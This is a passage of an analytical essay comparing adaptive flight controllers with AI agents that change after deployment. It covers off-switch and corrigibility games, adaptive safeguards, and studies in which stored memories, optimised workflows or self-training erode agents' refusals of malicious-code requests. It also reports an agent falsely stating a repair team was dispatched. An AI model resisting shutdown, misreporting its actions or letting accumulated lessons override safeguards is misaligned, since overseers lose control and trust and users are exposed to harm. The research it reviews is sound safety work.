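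The predicted probabilities became unreliable before the ranking did, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed late. The decline was more closely linked to missing or delayed inputs, such as recent vital signs, than to changes in the patients. Developers could hardly have tested for changes in hospital routine that had not happened yet, which supports the case against fixed models. But repairing the hospital's data supply might be better than letting the model adapt to missing or late data.

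A much larger study shows how easily changes in the world can look like a failure of the model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a fixed model that scores more than five million US veterans a year for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Among the highest-scoring tenth of veterans, the share who were hospitalised or died in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The share did not fall significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and the largest changes came with the pandemic.

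Over the same period, however, the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model always flags a tenth of veterans, so more of its flags were bound to be wrong. It still flagged about 48% of those who were later hospitalised or died. To avoid most of the extra false alarms, retraining would have had to make the model better than it was in 2016.

Some fixed models degrade slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, tested models on patients from 2018. On the same ranking measure, a model trained on 2008 data scored 85%, against 88% for one trained on 2017 data. Models of online text seem to degrade faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for Stack Exchange questions whose performance declined steadily over 52 weeks and was largely restored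 by retraining every 13 weeks.

Predicting such changes and building them in before release has proved difficult. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on tasks including news text, academic papers and satellite images. They tried to estimate a future version of a model from the trend in the weights of its past versions, but no method consistently beat using the latest version. In one news task, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher for a model left unchanged than for one updated every month. The models were small by current standards, but the difficulty is general, because past data do not reveal how the world will change.

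A developer can also accept a model that is less accurate at first but holds up better over time, much like choosing the higher fixed gain. *Drift Happens* (2026) reports that models built on a frozen, pretrained component were less accurate on data from their own period, but their accuracy declined more steadily afterwards.

All these findings support updating models, but the updates can happen offline. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibrating a model's outputs after small, frequent shifts and retraining it after large, lasting ones. People can do both between approved versions. More frequent updating is also not always better. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared updating policies on 1.35 million loans. Intervening only when measured drift crossed a threshold gave steadier performance than retraining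 every year and cut retraining costs by about 73%, with a modest loss of accuracy. They chose the thresholds after seeing all nine years of results, so a lender deciding year by year would probably do less well.

Late results are the difficulty with cancer-detection software, and they would also hold back a model that retrained itself in service. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to arrive. Runtime adaptation has a clear advantage over offline updates only when conditions change faster than people can respond and the system gets prompt feedback, as when an aircraft loses part of a wing.

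### Machines that keep learning what people want

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, some theorists go further and argue that a fixed objective is itself dangerous. If a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for collecting dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and collect it again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show how a reasonable-looking objective can go wrong. It proposes a game between a human and a robot in which the human's preferences determine the score for both. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what the human does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

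In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Without further information, the robot's best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot can infer that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average.

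Learning makes this robot more useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that it also makes a robot safer. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 70% chance of being worth 4 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −6.

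- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 if the human always decides correctly, because the human blocks the action when it is bad.

The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth 4, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would score higher by disabling the switch if the human sometimes blocked good actions by mistake. Besides being uncertain, the robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence, because a robot that cannot learn more about people's preferences acts exactly as if its average estimate were the truth. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both papers, has made this combination of uncertainty and learning the basis of a general approach to safe AI.

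In this approach, the robot's objective of serving the human's preferences and its rule for learning them stay fixed. Only its estimate of the preferences changes, like the gain under a fixed adaptive law. If the estimate carries over from one task to the next, this is runtime adaptation, and a certifier would face the familiar problem that the robot's behaviour in year five depends on what people have shown it by then.

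A robot could get the protection of the off-switch game without any lasting learning by following a fixed rule to propose every action and wait for approval. But people would soon tire of approving trivial actions. Learning reduces how often the robot has to ask, so part of the case for it here is convenience.

### When the robot's model of people is wrong

Learning can also reduce the uncertainty that keeps the robot safe. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. At the 70% estimate, waiting is still worth 2.34, compared with 1 for acting at once. Once learning raises the robot's estimate that the action is good above about 93%, acting at once is worth more. This is what the human would want on average if the estimate is right, but a wrong estimate leads the robot to act without supervision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related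 result, that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can defeat the approach. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. Only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says and ignores an order to shut down, because it rates the action above the alternatives in both cases. Learning can't fix this, because the robot only learns which of the two values applies, and one of them is wrong. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the robot can ever gain.

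Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that makes the robot obey a shutdown order. With this rule, the human can get an average of 0.9, but the rule fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey concludes that designers should rely on one small verified module instead of an error-free model of everything people might value. Such a module is a fixed safety component around a learning system, much like the verified monitor and backup in runtime assurance.

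*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. Designers who want to err towards obedience should therefore give the robot a model with more features. But such models are harder to compute with, and even recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions only for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

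The original assistance game also assumes that the human's preferences never change, so it does not show how a machine should follow them over a long life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that a system which treats preferences as static may in effect be rewarded for changing them. For example, a news app could raise its satisfaction scores by making its users easier to please. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that we cannot tell from satisfied preferences alone whether a system respected people's choices or shaped them. A system that keeps learning from people may therefore change the preferences it is trying to learn.

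*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixed values are not enough for robust alignment, but also that assistance games may be estimating something that does not exist. If some human values cannot be traded off against each other, there is no single true scale of preferences to learn.

The simplest reply to the alignment argument is that people could update the machine's objective themselves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an AI agent's goal so that the agent accepts such updates, but concedes that the agent may do serious damage before anyone requests one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety requirements, such as not interfering with shutdown, above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Neither approach needs the machine to rewrite its own objective in service. The alignment argument is persuasive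 against machines that treat their objective as certain and resist correction, but weaker against a fixed machine that people can stop and replace, as long as they notice the fault in time.

### Safeguards that learn from incidents

Attackers of AI agents may find new methods faster than developers can issue updates. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards that adapt while an agent is in use. The safeguards are a set of written safety rules and a guard, a smaller model that judges whether a proposed action is safe. The language model that performs the tasks stays frozen.

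After each task, another language model reads the record of what happened and the benchmark's result, and may revise the written rules. In one case, a user asked the agent to deal with power cuts in the north of a city. The agent was unsure which grid the user meant but sent a repair team to one anyway. It then reported that the team was on its way, although the system's records showed otherwise. The safeguard stored two lessons: do not change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and report what the records show.

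The guard changes more slowly. After 512 tasks, the researchers retrained it on its accumulated judgements, with a larger penalty for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm. They also penalised it for moving far from the original guard.

The full test had 1,024 tasks, some with ordinary safety risks and others with deliberate attacks.

| Safeguard | Tasks with an unsafe outcome |
|---|---|
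| None | 74.7% |
| SafeCoEvo, kept fixed | 28.4% |
| Best rival, also adaptive | 24.1% |
| SafeCoEvo, adapting rules only | 18.0% |
| SafeCoEvo, adapting rules and guard | 14.0% |

The agent also completed more of its tasks, so the safeguard did not reduce harm simply by blocking everything.

The researchers then froze the adapted safeguards and tested them on unfamiliar scenarios. In 200 attack scenarios, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with the original safeguards to zero with the adapted ones. By the 3/n rule, that supports a rate below 1.5% for attacks of the same kind. In 100 scenarios with ordinary risks, 17% of outcomes were unsafe with the original safeguards and 23% with the adapted ones. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign that the adaptation helped. Lessons from past attacks seem to carry over better than lessons from ordinary mistakes, perhaps because attacks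 resemble one another more.

These safeguards were frozen during the test, so a developer could have produced them offline and submitted them as a new version. The results on the stream of 1,024 tasks are better evidence for adapting in service, because each lesson there could help with the next task.

### What vouches for the safeguard

SafeCoEvo keeps the task model fixed and changes the monitor, which reverses the arrangement in runtime assurance. Each new version of the monitor must therefore be shown to be safe.

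In the experiment, the benchmark supplied a verdict after every task, and the system treated the verdict as the truth. A deployed agent would have to rely on users, automated checks or delayed complaints for feedback. Anyone who could influence that feedback might be able to teach the safeguard to permit something harmful. The automatic check on each rule change covers only the rule's structure, so a well-formatted but mistaken rule would pass. The learned rules come with an instruction that they grant the agent no new authority, but nothing guarantees that the language model will follow it.

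The guard's retraining shows why an outside check matters. On a separate validation set of 200 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5% to 6.6% by the thirteenth round of training and then rose again, while the training scores still looked good. Cheng and colleagues used the validation set to pick the best version. A guard that retrained itself without one might have continued training past that version.

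An operator could rerun those 200 tasks after every rule change. If the rules changed after each of the 1,024 tasks, that would take 204,800 runs, and some bad versions would still pass by chance. The operator could do less testing by putting a few fixed limits in ordinary code that no learned rule can loosen, such as a maximum payment or a ban on deleting backups. The adaptive safeguard could then reduce harm within those limits, and a regulator would have to verify only the limits. The limits would not cover harms that are hard to define in code, such as misleading a customer. For those, the operator would still depend on a safeguard that changes after its approval.

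## How adaptive flight controllers have performed

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the late 1950s, while SafeCoEvo's adaptive safeguards have been through one set of benchmark tests. Aircraft are an easier case than AI agents for testing whether people can trust a machine that adjusts itself, because engineers understand the physics of an aircraft far better than the behaviour of a language model.

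The most instructive case is the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it flew for about 12 minutes on average. On its highest flights it climbed above 350,000 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, and then fell back into dense air. The right gain therefore changed greatly within minutes. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select, and the third had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

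### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate. The controller multiplied the difference between this ideal rate and the actual rate by a gain, and used the result to move the tail surfaces.

The controller found the right gain by raising it until the loop was almost unstable and the tail surfaces began to oscillate very slightly. A filter detected this oscillation, and the controller lowered the gain whenever the amplitude passed a preset level. The controller therefore needed no airspeed measurements or table of gains.

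In the earlier worked example with two actuator lags, the loop became unstable at a gain of 16.2. A controller like the MH-96 would raise the gain to about 16.2 and hold it there. If denser air then doubled the effect of the control surfaces, the oscillation would grow and the controller would cut the gain to about 8. This design gives a very quick response, but it deliberately uses up the stability margin that engineers normally keep.

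### The first 64 flights

The MH-96 adaptive controller first flew on 20 December 1961. Pilots rated the aircraft that carried it about the same as the two with fixed controllers in most phases of flight. The fixed controllers damped oscillations by varying amounts, but always enough that pilots did not notice the difference.

The adaptive aircraft did better in thin air. During re-entry its high gain removed most of the swinging before the deceleration built up, while in the other two aircraft the swinging often continued and took up the pilot's full attention. Features other than the adaptation also contributed to the better ratings. An X-15 pilot's assessment, which NASA includes, credits the good handling above the atmosphere to automatic attitude holding, the way the stick commanded rotation, and a well-designed side stick, all of which a fixed controller could have had.

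NASA also tested the MH-96 in a simulator, changing the aircraft's natural stability until nobody could fly it unaided. The controller still gave acceptable handling as long as its gain was near the critical value.

In flight, the gain was often far from that value. Slack in the control linkages could absorb a small oscillation, so the gain would keep rising. During re-entry, the gain could stay at its maximum after the air had become dense enough to make that setting unstable. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements resembled the oscillation and drove the gain down. Pilots rarely noticed either error, but on one flight the gain fell so low that the pilot stopped using the automatic thruster control and switched to the manual system.

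NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the one it examines in detail, the pitch gain was at its maximum, so a fairly modest command from the pilot became a large command to the tail surfaces, which could not move fast enough to follow it. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so none of their movement was left for roll. The large command also masked the small oscillation that the controller was supposed to detect, and the gain rose further.

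Adaptation also hid faults. Ten electronic faults occurred over the whole programme and two affected performance, but pilots noticed only one. This was partly because most of the electronics were duplicated, and when one channel failed, the gain rose to compensate. An engine's fuel trim hides wear in the same way.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

The aircraft with the adaptive controller broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events.

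| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters |
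| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance, not the adaptive controller, started the accident, and that managers had not required the experiment to pass environmental tests because it was not considered critical to flight. The disturbance left Adams without reliable control, and he probably could not tell. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and his actions suggest that he read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard him report malfunctions, but they kept telling him that the flight was going well. Barshi and colleagues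 think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if the ground controllers had aborted the mission.

The controller contributed mainly in the last 17 seconds. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads that the controller's rapid oscillations put on the structure. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. But engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The design also let a controller fault interfere with the pilot's commands.

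In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, the saturated controller could no longer damp the aircraft's motions after the spin, and these motions continued until they overloaded the structure. In both accounts, the MH-96 obstructed the recovery.

Several other failures put the aircraft into the spin, so Rushby oversimplifies when he attributes the accident to adaptive control. Adams would have had a better chance with a fixed controller, but nobody can be sure that he would have pulled out of an upside-down dive at almost five times the speed of sound.

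The accident is also weak statistical evidence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies it as the only aerospace accident as of 2014 to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96. If a fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of its happening on a flight with the MH-96 would still have been about one in three. The case against the MH-96 rests on the mechanism that engineers found, which had already caused trouble on earlier flights.

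### Whether a modern design would have saved the aircraft

Supporters of adaptive control can reply that the MH-96 predates modern stability theory. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested this argument in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by simulating the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll.

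The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, departed from its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spinning dive, while its adaptive gains oscillated. This matches much of the real flight, but the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, in which an adaptive part adds corrections to a conventional controller with scheduled gains. The adaptive law accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces, so it does not respond to an error that no gain could remove. Given the same failure, this controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

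Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, which goes beyond their evidence. They had no flight recordings of the accident and worked from the radio transcript, so they assumed the 80% loss. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* and found that electrical, control and instrument failures together influenced the pilot's decisions. A better adaptive law would not have corrected a misread instrument. The simulation does support the narrower conclusion that a modern controller can handle a failure that the MH-96 cannot.

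### NASA's F-15 tests

NASA returned to adaptive control with a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2006 in which a neural network learned while engineers introduced failures through the control system. The network added corrections to a conventional controller. Bosworth's presentation on the project shows that engineers limited the size of the network's weights and used dead zones.

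In one test, engineers froze one of the two stabilators, the moving halves of the horizontal tail. A pitch command then had half the expected effect and also made the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, both with and without the network, and rated the handling on a standard scale.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that adaptation generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. This is an oscillation in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion, so each one makes the next swing worse.

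Pilots also adapt, so the pilot and the adaptive controller respond to each other's changes, but stability proofs for adaptive laws usually leave the pilot out. If the aircraft's response changes while the pilot is getting used to it, a correction that worked a few seconds ago may now be too large. Nguyen cites the F-15 oscillations as an example of harmful interaction between people and adaptive systems, and attributes such problems to delayed responses and to people's poor awareness of what the system is doing.

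A second test went better. Engineers changed the signal to the canards, small wings near the nose, to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* compares flights with and without the network and reports better stability margins with it on. One reason for the different outcomes may be that this failure affected only pitch, while the frozen stabilator also mixed pitch with roll.

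Engineers chose both failures in advance and simulated them on an intact aircraft. The tests show that adaptation can help with some large changes, but not that it can handle unforeseen damage.

### From the F/A-18 to a Moon rocket

NASA's most successful adaptive controller does much less than the MH-96. It is part of the Space Launch System, the rocket for the agency's Artemis flights to the Moon. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that the rocket already has a conventional controller with scheduled gains. The adaptive part multiplies that controller's commands by a number k, which is normally 1. In simplified form, k follows

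(1/c) × dk/dt = Ke × ye − Ks × ys − (k − 1),

where c, Ke and Ks are fixed positive numbers. The signal ye grows when the rocket responds differently from a reference model, and raises k. The signal ys grows when the engine commands contain rapid oscillations, and lowers k. The last term pulls k back to 1 when both signals fade.

That last term is a form of leakage that returns the gain to the setting engineers have tested, rather than pulling it towards zero. In the early versions, k also had to stay between 0.5 and 2, so even a badly wrong adjustment could only halve or double the response, which rockets normally have enough margin to tolerate.

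NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* acknowledges that the rocket controller's design borrows from the X-15. Like the MH-96, the controller lowers the gain when it detects rapid oscillation. But its designers ruled out raising the gain to the point where oscillation begins, and they wanted the controller to adapt only when the rocket behaved abnormally.

In 2013 NASA tested the controller on a piloted F/A-18 fighter, which engineers had programmed to respond as slowly as the much heavier rocket. The aircraft flew 95 trajectories resembling a launch, some normal and some with simulated problems. Engineers also deliberately set off an unstable vibration in the airframe, and the adaptive controller suppressed it. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the flights increased engineers' confidence in the algorithm while there was still time to change its design.

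*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes the two-year study that followed. Its simulations varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings. The adaptive part made little difference, because the fixed controller could already handle all the expected variations. It still made little difference when the researchers doubled most of the variations.

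Engineers designed 48 extreme cases to stress the adaptive part. In one, the engines' steering interacted with the bending of the rocket and produced a growing oscillation. Without adaptation, the steering actuators worked so hard that they would have failed. With adaptation, k fell and the actuators survived, although they exceeded their specified limit near the end.

On average, the adaptive part added 5 decibels of gain margin, so the rocket could tolerate a further 1.8-fold error in its gain before losing control, but slightly less delay. The study also produced a stability proof, but only for a modified version of the algorithm and for two of its three terms. VanZwieten and colleagues found no way to extend the proof to the third term, which lowers the gain, so engineers assessed it with approximate methods and simulations.

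The rocket first flew, without a crew, on 16 November 2022. For most of the ascent, k stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw as the two boosters burned out, because their thrust did not fall at exactly the same rate, but it stayed within the range engineers had predicted. It also moved more in roll than they had expected, probably because of friction in the engine mountings.

This flight is good evidence that a tightly limited adaptive controller can operate on a normal flight without doing harm. It provides little evidence about whether the controller can save a rocket, because it was hardly needed. VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets lost in the 1990s that similar software might have saved, but the best evidence for that benefit still comes from simulations and the F/A-18. The ascent was also too short to reveal the slow drift that might develop over years of service.

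### Learning between flights on the X-62A

Engineers can get some of the benefit of learning without letting a controller change during flight. DARPA's X-62A programme put machine-learning agents in control of a modified F-16 fighter. Engineers trained the agents on the ground, flew them, studied the results and loaded revised versions before later flights.

DARPA reported in 2024 that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, though DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The teams practised defensive manoeuvres before attacking ones.

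Each flight used an identifiable version, so engineers could trace a fault to the software that caused it. The software was what the FAA calls learned AI, but it was revised far more often than a civil approval process could handle. This was possible because the programme was an experiment with test pilots aboard. The method also cannot help an aircraft damaged in flight, because the software is updated only after landing.

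### Why airliners still do without adaptive control

Jacklin wrote in 2008 that truly adaptive flight control, as opposed to gain scheduling, had not been deployed commercially. That is very probably still true of certified civil aircraft, since regulators had approved no adaptive controllers by 2018 and the FAA still regards learning systems as a research topic.

This no longer holds for aerospace as a whole, because the Space Launch System carries an adaptive controller as standard equipment. But NASA approved its own rocket and did not need a civil regulator's agreement. Military users may also accept more risk. Jacklin lists guided munitions among the uses under development, and suggests that some failures might be tolerable over restricted airspace but not civilian airspace. Small drones are harder to assess because, as Nguyen reports, many manufacturers develop proprietary avionics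 without following traditional aerospace practice. Some may therefore use adaptive controllers that never appear in certification records.

Jacklin argues that adaptive flight controllers are not in civil use because there is no agreed way to certify adaptive software. Missing proofs are part of that problem, but NASA was still able to fly a controller with only a partial proof because the adaptive adjustments were small and the fixed controller was adequate without them.

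A lack of need for adaptation explains more of the record on intact aircraft. The fixed X-15s handled about as well as the adaptive one in most conditions, and the Moon rocket's fixed controller worked under every expected variation. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues warn in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that engineers sometimes propose learning systems where simpler technology would work better. Airliners fly in well-known conditions that scheduled gains already cover.

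The cost of approval reduces this weak demand further. NASA's controller took about two years to design, one to flight-test and two to verify in depth, followed by about six more years of checks alongside the rest of the rocket. A civil manufacturer would face similar work without knowing what evidence the regulator would accept, and the first company to try would also have to pay to settle that question. Few companies would find this worthwhile if the benefit is a slightly smoother response on an aircraft that already flies well.

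Damaged aircraft do need something better than scheduled gains. The main obstacle to using adaptive control on them is a lack of evidence. The F-15 tests came closest to providing that evidence, but in the test with a jammed tail surface, the adaptation that improved pitch response also made the aircraft harder to control in roll.

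## Whether fixing the model makes an AI agent predictable

An AI agent built on a frozen language model resembles what the FAA calls learned AI, since training stops before release. But experiments since 2025 show that freezing an agent's weights is not enough to keep it predictable, so aviation's rule does not carry over to agents. In one experiment, an agent whose weights never changed refused nearly all requests for malicious code at first, but only about half after it had stored advice from ordinary programming work.

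### What can change in a deployed agent

The weights are only one of five parts of an agent that can change after release. Another is the context, the model's current input text, which includes its instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls so far. The agent may also add to its memory, write or download new tools, and change its workflow, which is how the surrounding program orders its calls to the model and uses the answers.

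At each step, the model turns its input into a probability for every possible next action:

chance of each action = f(instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved memory, task so far).

Training determines f, and freezing the weights keeps f the same, but any of its inputs can still change. If two customers send the same refund request, one on Monday and one on Friday, the agent may refuse the first and approve the second because of a note it stored on Wednesday.

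A frozen model still gives the same probabilities for the same full input, so one could argue that the agent has not really changed. But testers cannot predict the agent's behaviour without knowing everything it will read and store, just as they cannot predict an adaptive controller's behaviour from its fixed rule without knowing its history.

### How agent memory differs from controller state

Certifiers do accept fixed controllers that hold state, such as the PID autopilot with its running total of past errors. Engineers can work out everything this total can do. If they cap its effect at 5 degrees, the total can add between −5 and +5 degrees to the aileron command, whatever has happened during the flight, and it has no other effect. Because the effect is proportional to the total, engineers can analyse the whole range at once.

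An agent's memory is text, so it has no such range. Changing one word in a note can reverse its meaning, and limiting a note's length does not limit its effect. The same note can also act in several ways. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), stored content can become part of the prompt, a constraint on a plan, an input to a tool or a rule in the workflow.

A controller also overwrites its old total with the new one, whereas an agent may keep both old and new versions of a fact. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes failures in which the agent has the current version in its context but acts on an outdated one. Better memory search does not fix these failures, because the search had already found the current version.

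*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls persistent memory a "privileged state variable" and recommends controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting it. These controls can keep attackers out and remove old notes, but they include no equivalent of the autopilot's 5-degree cap to limit what an approved note can make the agent do.

### Four levels of restriction

Developers can freeze more than the weights. Each row of this table includes the restrictions in the rows above it.

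| Restriction | What it rules out | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weights | Retraining in service | Instructions, tools, workflow, memory, context |
| Also fix the instructions and tools, including the workflow | New tools and self-written instructions | Memory, context |
| Also make memory read-only | Storing lessons for later tasks | Context, and any conversation or files left over from earlier tasks |
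| Also reset the agent after every task | Any carry-over inside the agent | Context within one task, and the outside world |

If only an agent's weights are fixed, it can still adapt at runtime, because the notes and tools it keeps have a lasting effect on its behaviour. Making its memory read-only prevents most of this adaptation, and a full reset prevents the rest. With either measure, developers can still improve the agent between versions by writing better notes offline and releasing them after testing, as with learned AI.

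### Agents that retrain or rebuild themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to an agent's weights, workflow, tools and memory separately. To study changes to the weights, they examined four models, each with 7 or 14 billion weights, that had set themselves programming problems and trained on the results. All four scored worse after this training on every safety benchmark they were given. One programming model refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before the training and 0.6% afterwards.

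A computer-operating agent trained on tasks chosen to address its own failures also got worse. In a test of 140 risky tasks, its rate of unsafe completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose steeply on phishing websites but fell on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. The models tested were small, and some refused few harmful requests to begin with, so larger ones may degrade less. Shao and colleagues tried extra safety training on one model, and it recovered only part of the loss.

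Fixing the weights would prevent that decline, but refusals can also fall while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for the best workflow for programming tasks, with a model whose weights were fixed. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three separate answers with the model and selected among them. The share of malicious requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

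The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, even when they were more harmful. Such a step can look like harmless quality control and still remove most of a model's refusals. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the step chose a refusal only when all three answers were refusals, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the measured figure. Answers to the same request are not independent, so other changes in the workflow probably contributed.

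Agents also made and accepted unsafe tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in one where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Shao and colleagues also gave agents software projects with hidden malicious code and asked them to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and an instruction to check for safety first raised this to 69%. An operator can avoid both problems by keeping the set of tools fixed, provided that somebody has checked the original set.

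### Advice from ordinary programming work

Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, for the memory experiment. The agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and summarised its attempts as written strategies. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the strategies in its context.

| Result | Without memory | With memory |
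|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Refusals fell from 159 to 87, and successes rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 requests that were no longer refused led to attempts that did not count as successes.

The experiment has a flaw, because the prompt changed along with the memory. The version with memory also encouraged the model to use the strategies to complete the current task, which may itself have made the model more willing to comply. A run with the same wording but no strategies would have shown how much. When the researchers instead told the model to treat its memories as reference only and decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9% and successes fell to 13.1%. The wording therefore matters, but most of the decline in refusals remained.

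The customer-service experiment shows how suddenly memory can change behaviour. An agent handled 100 simulated requests and stored the rating it received for each. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety was stable through round 50 but collapsed at round 60. Between those tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to favour refunds whether or not the customer deserved one. An inspector who checked the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. However, this was a single run, and ten requests per test are too few to measure the size of the change.

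Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past experiences in which a questionable shortcut tended to earn good results. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without those experiences. The researchers built the cases to tempt the agent, and the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The results show that a few bad lessons can override a model's usual judgement, but not how often an agent would pick up such lessons by itself.

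### Experience from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested a wider range of models with fixed weights and let them gather experience only from harmless tasks. One memory system extracted reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks and was then frozen, while the other kept adding lessons as the agent worked. The researchers measured how often seven models carried out harmful tasks on three benchmarks, two involving websites and one a simulated household.

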